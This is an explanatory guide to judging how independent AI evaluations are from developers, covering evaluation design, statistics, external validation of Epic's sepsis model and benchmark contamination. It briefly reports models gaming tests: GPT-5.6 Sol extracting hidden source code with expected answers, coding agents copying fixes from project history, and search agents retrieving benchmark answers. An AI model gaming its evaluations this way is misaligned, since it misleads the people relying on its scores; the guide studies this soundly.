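# How to judge whether an AI evaluation is independent of the system's developer

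## The parts of an evaluation and the developer's possible role in each

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that yields a score or a judgement about what the system can or will do. A hospital may rely on one when it buys software that reads chest X-rays, and a government may use one to find out whether a chatbot could help someone attack a computer network. The developer, the company or team that built the system, often runs the test itself. Because developers have an interest in the outcome, buyers and regulators look for evaluators outside the company. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the field's science and its independence.

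An evaluation can be independent of the developer in some parts and not in others. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR used its own suite of software tasks and its own software for running them. It also took no fee. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* rules out compensation for this work, though companies do supply access and free usage. But OpenAI provided the versions of the model that METR tested, along with a setup guide, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review did not lead it to change any conclusion, or any wording it cared about. It adds in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

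METR was free to decide on the tasks and owed OpenAI no fee, but OpenAI controlled access to the model and could veto part of the findings. Breaking an evaluation into parts like this lets a reader judge which parts of a result rely on what the developer says, and how much that could have changed the result. Someone commissioning an evaluation can use the same breakdown to decide which terms to insist on.

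### The chain of steps

To produce an evaluation, someone has to state the claim, collect data, write the tasks and scoring rules, choose a version of the system, run the test, score it, decide what to publish, and pay for the work. The developer can be involved in any of these steps.

One part of an evaluation is the claim it is meant to support. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", which sounds like a fact about the model, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a system can do when the evaluator tries hard to draw it out, claims that its safeguards withstand an attack, and claims that it outperforms another system under equal conditions. A test designed for one kind of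 claim is poor support for another. A developer who chooses the claim will tend to pick one the system can meet. This need not be deliberate, since engineers test what they have been working on.

The developer may also decide whether an outsider tests the system. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for outside testing of dangerous capabilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to the developer.

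The next part of an evaluation is its data, such as X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, exam questions or pieces of broken code. Data provenance means where the data came from, who collected and labelled them, and who has held them since. When the developer gathered the test data, they often resemble the training data in unintended ways, for example because both sets of X-rays came from the same scanner at the same hospital and the same radiologists labelled them. Public data carry a different risk, contamination, which means that the system has already been exposed to the tasks, their answers or close variants. The usual defence is a held-out set of test tasks, which someone withholds so that the developer cannot see them or train on them. The US standards institute NIST launched a programme on this principle in July 2026. It will begin with models that process images as well as text, according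 to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Evaluators should hide some data from themselves too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests adjusting prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. An outsider who tunes and reports on the same items will inflate the score even if the developer is not involved. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation.

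A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Whoever writes it decides what counts as success, such as whether half an answer earns half a mark or whether a correct answer in the wrong format earns anything. A developer with a say in these decisions can propose dropping tasks as faulty after seeing which ones its system failed. Some of those tasks will be faulty, so this practice is hard to police. An organisation can also write tasks without running them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models.

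The version tested deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because one product name can cover several systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside assessors of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking received early checkpoints (snapshots from partway through development) as well as the final launch candidates. A developer can have an innocent reason for providing a snapshot, since an evaluator who wants to test before release has to start before the final version exists. Even so, the resulting score applies to the snapshot and not necessarily to the released system.

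An evaluator needs a harness to run the test, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model attempts a task. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, means evaluating the harness and the model together. OpenAI notes that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. The harness is a large part of elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out a system's best performance. Another part is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the top of that range.

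Here the developer knows more than an outside evaluator because it has worked with the model for months. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own software for coding agents. This help is useful, but it makes part of the outsider's measurement depend on the developer's tool and advice.

### Turning answers into a score

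The score on many tests is the share of tasks the system got right. Medical tests often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. Ten patients who have a tumour and ten who do not make 100 pairs of one with and one without. If the model ranks the patient with the tumour higher in 85 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The choice of patients affects the AUC a good deal. Replacing some borderline non-cases with plainly healthy people will normally raise it, even if the model is unchanged. The AUC also leaves out the score at which the software raises an alarm, which somebody, often the developer, has to set.

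Any such score has a margin of chance, because a different sample of tasks would have given a different result. The standard error measures it. For a proportion *p* on *n* tasks,

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

A system that solves 140 of 200 tasks scores 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from 64% to 76%. The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from a larger pool. If ten questions are about the same passage of text, for example, the true uncertainty is larger. Using results from 22 models on three common benchmarks, NIST found that a more elaborate statistical model often measures the uncertainty more precisely.

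For some measures, the range around the estimate is very wide. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A developer could quote only the middle figure, or only the top one, without lying.

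### Publishing and paying

A developer can sometimes review a report before publication and ask for material to be removed, or redacted. It can fairly ask to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not findings it dislikes. Outsiders would need to see the contract to tell which kind of material the developer can have removed, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that the terms are rarely public. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

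A developer can compensate an evaluator with access instead of money. An evaluator who takes no fee still needs access to the next model, and Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work on how researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to losing that access. Of the fifteen evaluation reports on METR's list, twelve were done in partnership with the developer, which gives a sense of how common this dependence is. The three done without company involvement all concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download those models.

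### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished being independent from looking independent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls the first "independence of mind" (other auditors say "independence in fact"), which its auditing standards define as a state of mind free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Auditors are independent in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that their integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. One threat GAO lists is the authority to overrule the auditors' judgement about what belongs in the report. This authority counts as a threat even if nobody uses it.

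GAO wrote these rules for audits of government bodies and their programmes, so they do not bind AI evaluators, but they are useful for analysing the GPT-5.6 Sol case. If METR's account is right, its judgement was independent in fact, but its independence in appearance was incomplete because OpenAI had blocking power. METR acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so in practice most checks of independence are checks of the evaluator's circumstances.

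Adan and colleagues give the most useful definition of independence for AI evaluations. An evaluation is independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the system's developers or the organisations that provide the testing infrastructure. Infrastructure matters because a university may have no obligations to the developer but still run every test on computing credits that a cloud company can withdraw. Adan and colleagues also require that the evaluator be able to run and repeat the tests, and be institutionally secure enough to keep doing so. Their definition builds on AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

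That definition depends heavily on what counts as "undue". Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. That seems like the right line, although a determined company can present a disagreement about conclusions as a factual correction.

### Why a gap between two scores is not a measure of bias

Suppose a developer reports 75% and an outside evaluator gets 70%, each using its own sample of 200 tasks. Chance alone could easily produce the five-point gap, so the gap doesn't show that the developer was biased. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is about 4.5 points.

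With thousands of tasks, chance explains little of the gap between the developer's score and an outsider's, but the gap still has too many other possible causes. The outsider probably used different data, received a different version of the system, ran it in a different harness and marked the answers by different rules. The gap alone can't separate the effects of these differences from any favouritism by the developer.

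In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule alone changed the result more than twentyfold. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If OpenAI had published the highest figure and METR the lowest, many readers would have taken the difference for dishonesty.

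Changes to a test cause the same confusion when results are compared over time. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite and new testing infrastructure in January, it plotted its old and new estimates together so that readers could see how the change affected them. Comparisons between a developer's results and an outsider's rarely show the effect of differences in method.

Selection also causes gaps between published and retested scores. If a developer tries twenty configurations and reports the best, that configuration will usually score lower on a retest, even if every run was honest, because part of its winning score was luck. The published score is still inflated, and a buyer should care about that whatever the developer's motive. The remedy is to test the chosen configuration afresh rather than to accuse the developer of fraud. To attribute a gap to one cause, an evaluator must hold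 everything else fixed, for example by keeping the same version, harness and scoring and changing only the data. Such a comparison deserves far more weight than a raw gap.

A match between an outside evaluator's score and the developer's also proves little. An outsider who uses the developer's data, harness and scoring rules will reproduce the developer's score, including any errors in it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check early results against developer-reported scores and to investigate large discrepancies, since a faulty setup may be giving them a degraded version of the model. This is good advice, but if evaluators look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's, their results will drift towards the developer's.

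### An independent evaluation can be wrong

Independence removes one source of bias from an evaluation, but it doesn't make the evaluator competent. OpenAI lists ordinary ways for a test to fail, including wrong answer keys, missing files and tasks that no system could solve. The list is fair, though OpenAI has an interest in pointing out such failures. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the harness preserves relevant context as the interaction grows, so an outside evaluator whose harness lacks that feature would underestimate the model.

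Who gains from such a mistake depends on the claim being tested. Weak elicitation makes a commercial product look worse than it is, which is unfair to the developer. In a test for dangerous abilities, it makes the model look safer than it is, which benefits the developer and may mislead everyone else. Outside evaluators can also be biased, and GAO lists political and ideological convictions among the threats to an auditor's objectivity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has judged the science not mature enough for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but it still values them as a check on companies' claims.

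Each link in the chain therefore needs its own question, about the quality of the work as well as who controlled it.

| Link | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Who decided what the evaluation would test, and did they fix it before seeing results? | A dated plan |
| Collect data | Did the developer collect, label or hold the test data, and could the system have met them before? | A record of data provenance and a contamination check |
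| Write tasks and scoring rules | Who wrote them, and could the developer see or change them? | Named authors and a list of dropped tasks |
| Choose the version | Is the tested version the one people will use? | An exact version identifier and the state of its safeguards |
| Run the test | Who ran it, in whose harness, and with how much elicitation? | Settings, budget and full logs |
| Score it | Who ruled on doubtful cases such as cheating, and how large is the standard error? | Results under each plausible rule |
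| Decide what to publish | Could the developer delay, cut or block the report? | The contract terms on review and redaction |
| Pay for it all | Who supplied money, access or computing, and could they withdraw it? | A statement of funding and support in kind |

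## Testing on data the developer did not collect

A developer of medical AI usually builds a model on part of one collection of patient records and tests it on the rest. The score measures how well the model works on patients from the same source, but a hospital that buys the software needs to know how well it will work on a different group of patients. Clinical researchers therefore ask for external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a different place, time or population than the data used to build it. They have done this often enough to show how much a score can change when only the data change.

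### How far the test data are from the developer's

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) grades 169 studies of AI for kidney disease by how well each separated its test data from its training data. The scale rises from no clear validation to testing on splits of one dataset, then on later patients from the same source, then on patients from other institutions, and finally on a wholly independent cohort. Only 17 studies tested on data from another region or institution, and only four on an independent cohort.

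In a random split, the developer sets aside perhaps a fifth of the records for testing before building the model. Cross-validation repeats this several times, each time with a different fifth. This catches overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training patients and does badly on other patients. It can't reveal a dependence on something all the records share, such as the scanner. A careless split doesn't catch overfitting either. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, cite an analysis of brain scans in which slices from one person's scan could end up in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was about 67% when each person's slices were kept in one set, and mixing them inflated it by roughly 26 percentage points.

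Testing on later patients at the same hospital shows whether a model's performance changes over time. New treatments, a new laboratory machine or a change in billing rules can weaken a model, and a random split hides this because it mixes old and new records. But later patients still see the same staff, so a model that relies on that hospital's practices will keep its score.

Testing at a second hospital exposes those habits, but it exposes fewer of them if the two hospitals are similar. Hospitals in the same group, for example, may share protocols, software and even specialists. The result also comes from only one extra hospital, and a third may give a very different figure.

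Testing on another population, such as a different country, age group or type of clinic, shows how widely the developer's claim applies. A bad result isn't always a reason to reject the model, since a buyer who treats only adults can ignore a failure on children.

Some published papers use "external" loosely. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a blood-test study whose "external" test set was a held-out part of its single Brazilian cohort. They did not count such tests as external, however large the held-out part, and readers should not either.

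### Ranking patients and stating their risk

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but many clinical models also estimate each patient's risk. Calibration is how closely those estimates match what happens. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every estimate from a well-calibrated model would make the estimates too low, but the AUC wouldn't change because the patients would stay in the same order.

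The simplest check compares totals:

O/E = (cases observed) / (sum of the predicted risks).

*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a model for detecting sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs) in general practice. Its developers also tried the model on data from two Dutch hospitals. On 440 patients at a teaching hospital, the fuller version had a respectable AUC of 0.84, but its ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) was 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model predicted the right number of cases overall. If the error were even across patients, about 30 of every 100 people with a stated risk of 20% would have sepsis. A doctor who treated everyone with a stated risk above 20% would then be treating only people whose actual risk was above 30%.

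A hospital can often correct a model's calibration with a modest set of its own records, by shifting all the predicted risks up or down, but a model that ranks patients poorly usually has to be replaced. Someone must measure calibration before it can be corrected, and Suleiman and colleagues found that only 12 of their 169 studies had done so.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software runs in many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of the condition. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that weighs items in a patient's record. It produces a new score from 0 to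 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital sets the threshold for an alert. Epic built the model on records from three healthcare organisations and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the data Epic used to develop it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), and chance cannot explain the gap between this result and the performance Epic reported.

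The counts show what this meant on the wards. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore flagged 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%, or about one alert in eight.

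A reader who has only the rounded percentages can approximate the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis as sensitivity × prevalence ÷ alert rate, here 0.33 × 0.07 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 13%. Stays without an alert were only slightly less likely to involve sepsis (5.4% of 31,484) than stays overall (6.6%). Clinicians had already started timely antibiotics for all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, so there was one potentially useful alert for every 38 flagged stays.

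Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the complaint about the threshold is weaker because the study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms and missed more sepsis, but the AUC would still have been 0.63.

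Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had in effect measured how well the model predicts that clinicians will recognise sepsis, and a buyer could easily mistake that figure for how well it predicts sepsis itself.

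### Which predictions count

An alarm is useful only if it comes before the doctors act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's AUC in three ways for 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. Counting every score up to discharge gave 0.87, which is better than Epic had reported. Counting only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis gave 0.62. Counting only scores from before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, gave 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. About 5% of the alerts in that early period were right, which is also the share of all stays that involved sepsis.

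Kamran and colleagues attribute much of this fall to label leakage, where a model's inputs reveal the answer. The Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already. In 85% of the sepsis stays, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. But records also hold less information early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Leakage therefore looks real but may account for less than half of the Epic model's fall.

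An outside team produced all three of the Epic model's figures at one hospital, using data that Epic had not collected. The AUC varied by 0.40 depending on which predictions the team counted. That is twice the difference between the top of Epic's reported range and the 0.63 that Wong, Otles and colleagues found.

### Other hospitals and a second version

Epic's sepsis model also did poorly at hospitals other than Michigan. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine of them, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. The model's AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which compared Epic's own figures for five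 of its models with the combined results of outside studies.

| What the Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies | Number of outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within months to a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

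The deterioration model scored almost the same on outside data, so scores do not always fall there. The combined figures also need care. Two of the three sepsis studies come from the same Michigan hospital and cover overlapping dates. For the model that predicts death, two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the study of 215,731 people aged 65 or older found 0.82. Much of that model's apparent loss may come from the choice of patients.

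Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians reacted, version 2 still reached 0.80 to 0.90. This time the results supported the developer's claim, and version 2 did not show the sharp drop in performance that Kamran and colleagues had found in version 1.

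Still, all four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the result does not cover a hospital that installs it as supplied. The researchers also followed Epic's recommendation to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold could get an alarm that performs very differently.

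In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without tuning at three hospitals around Boston. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for a patient with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. When the team instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, the AUC dropped to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Hourly results also depend on choices, such as how many hours ahead to look, but they are closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts will experience.

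### Results across many models

The Epic findings fit a wider pattern. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed AI that reads medical images. Most of the algorithms did worse on external data than on the developer's, and about a quarter lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Among the 264 Parkinson's studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed, the median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 had tested on outside data. Ten of those allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results, and performance was lower on the outside data in eight and higher in two. For the studies that measured accuracy, the changes ranged from a loss of 29.0 percentage points, for a model based on brain scans, to a gain of 1.8. The accuracy of a model based on electrical brain recordings rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, and that of a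 model combining several kinds of data fell only from 97.5% to 96.2% on a separate cohort. A voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on another collection of recordings, and the AUC of a model based on blood and other fluids fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

Ten pairs can't establish a standard correction for other models' scores, and Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against using them that way. Researchers who report both figures are a self-selected group, and some external test sets were tiny, including one of 42 scans. At that size, a score of 95% has a standard error of more than three points, so a small gain or loss means very little. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026), a review of diabetes models, reports a milder drop, from an AUC of 0.96 internally to 0.90 externally, for a model that combines wearable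 devices, glucose monitors and genetic data.

### Why scores change on new data

Case mix, the range of patients a hospital sees, can by itself change a score substantially. In the Boston data, among patients who attended the same hospitals in the same months, version 2 of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.87 for those under 34, 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69, and 0.75 for those over 69. A hospital that treats mainly older people could have got an AUC near 0.75 from the same software.

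Equipment affects the data a model receives. Scanners differ in resolution and contrast, microphones pick up different noise, and some laboratories return results faster than others. Version 2 of Epic's model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count arrives, so how many patients it covers depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory is.

Hospital staff bill for the same illness in different ways. A model trained on billing codes from three organisations therefore also learns some of their billing habits, which will not match those elsewhere.

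The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the choice of patients. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a standard research definition. Many validation studies count an alert one hour before the official onset as a success, but that is six hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

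Models also learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have little to do with the disease. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well by recognising that machine's images. The shortcut stops working at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. Epic's first model used clinicians' orders as a shortcut, and this also worked at Michigan, where the AUC over whole stays was 0.87. New data alone won't expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Kamran and colleagues exposed the model's reliance on orders by changing which predictions they counted.

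### A harder population or a worse model

A model's AUC can fall even when its predictions are just as accurate. Suppose a model states every patient's risk correctly at two hospitals. At hospital A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, which gives an AUC of 0.74. At hospital B, half have a 30% risk and half have a 50% risk, and the AUC is only 0.60. It is lower because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes those who will have the outcome harder to distinguish from those who won't.

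An evaluator can calculate how much of a fall to expect from case mix. Take every ordered pair of different patients *i* and *j* at the new hospital, with stated risks *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ:

expected AUC = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *p*ᵢ is larger than *p*ⱼ, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The term *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) is the chance that *i* has the condition and *j* does not. The result is the AUC the model would achieve at the new hospital if its stated risks were correct there. Suppose that the developer reported 0.74 and the new hospital measures 0.60. If the expected AUC is also 0.60, case mix accounts for the whole fall. If the expected AUC is still 0.74, the model's predictions don't hold at the new hospital. The calculation needs real probabilities, so an evaluator would first have to convert a score like Epic's, which ranks patients from 0 to 100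 without stating a risk.

Running a second model on the same patients is often simpler, and both Kamran and colleagues and Wong, Currey and colleagues did this. If a model built on the new hospital's own records also scores badly, the patients are hard to tell apart with the information available. If it scores much better, the problem is the old model. Comparing scores within narrow groups, such as patients over 69 at both hospitals, is a rougher check that needs no new model.

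For a buyer whose patients resemble hospital B's, 0.60 is the relevant figure, whatever the cause. The cause does matter when judging whether the developer overstated its results and whether a rival product would do better.

### New data and new people

Many external validations are the developers' own work. *Development and validation of a nutrition-integrated nomogram for predicting 28-day mortality* presents a tool for predicting death from sepsis and also externally validates it, with an AUC of 0.823 on 120 patients from another medical centre. Of these patients, 60 had died and 60 had survived, whereas average mortality was about 25% in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of 84 studies. A sample that is half deaths can fairly test how well a model ranks patients by risk, but it is a poor test of calibration, because a model with accurate risks for ordinary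 patients would seem to predict far too few deaths.

Testing on another hospital's records guards against a model that works at only one site. But the developer can still choose the hospital, the exclusions and the definition of a case, and can decide not to report a disappointing result. Researchers have tried to measure how much this freedom affects results by comparing validations by a model's own developers with validations by others.

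A team with no ties to the developer may still test a model on data the developer used. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies, 46 named the same public collection of patient data, the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative. An independent team that reruns a developer's model on that collection can confirm the calculation but will learn little about patients elsewhere. The 2021 test of Epic's model deserves more weight than most partly because both the data and the evaluators were new.

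### Checks to make on the data

The same checks apply to AI systems outside medicine. If one team writes 1,000 questions to a template and hides 200 of them from the developer, the hidden questions still reflect the team's habits, much as records held out at random from one hospital still reflect that hospital's practices. Anyone judging a test can ask for the following.

- A record of data provenance. If the test data are a held-out part of the developer's own dataset, treat the score as internal, whatever the report calls it.
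- Evidence that no person, document or piece of code appears in both the training and the test data. For a model trained on much of the internet, this means a contamination check.
- A comparison between the test cases and the cases the system will meet in use, with separate scores for the groups that matter to the buyer.
- The exact definition of a correct answer, and a list of what the system could see at the moment it gave one. Antibiotic orders should prompt the question of whether users will have that information in time.
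- A count of every exclusion, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.
- The number of false alarms for each true one at the threshold people will use, and the O/E ratio if the system states probabilities.
- Results from several outside sites, listed one by one. An average of 0.65 is little help to a hospital that could get anything from 0.54 to 0.72.
- A silent trial on the buyer's own cases before anyone relies on the output. Patel and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for hospitals, and it is the only check on the list that uses exactly the right population.

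## Checking whether the system has seen the test

A hospital's private records are usually new to a medical model, but language models have often seen test questions that have been on the web for years, because developers train them on huge collections of web pages. A model that has seen the questions may score well from memory, as a student might after seeing the exam paper. Checking for this takes separate work, no matter who runs the test.

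### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a system to see a test is through its training data. Someone posts a benchmark with its answers, a crawler copies the page, and the developer trains on the copy without noticing. Developers often search their training data for word sequences that match a benchmark and delete what they find, but a reworded question gets past that search. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. Translation hides a match even better, since an Arabic copy of an English question shares almost no word sequences with it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), which deals with Arabic text, notes that even small wording changes can alter a detector's result.

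Sometimes a test's questions are secret but the material they are based on is public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports. A model that has read the reports can recall the answer without having seen the question.

A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six sets of medical questions. The study's main agent retrieved the answer from the web for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older exam collection. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set.

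The effect on total scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark. Their agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches found no trace of the benchmark. With so few questions, chance could easily produce that gap. On MedMCQA, the agent scored lower on all questions (87.3%) than on those where it found no trace (90.2%), perhaps because it searched longer on hard questions and so found more leaks. Anthropic reported a small effect for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Its improved checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

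The test environment can also contain the answers. SWE-Bench Pro takes its coding tasks from the history of real software projects. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from a ranking of coding agents because some models had copied the fix from a project's saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After a different test replaced it, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

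Testing can itself leak the questions. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send them there. The developer then has a copy, and could work out the answers and train on them.

Finally, a developer can gradually fit a model to a public benchmark without any leak, by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best. On a 200-task test with a standard error of 3.2 points, if a developer tries twenty equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 6 points too high. The real figure will be lower because versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, but the best score is still inflated even if the developer publishes every score.

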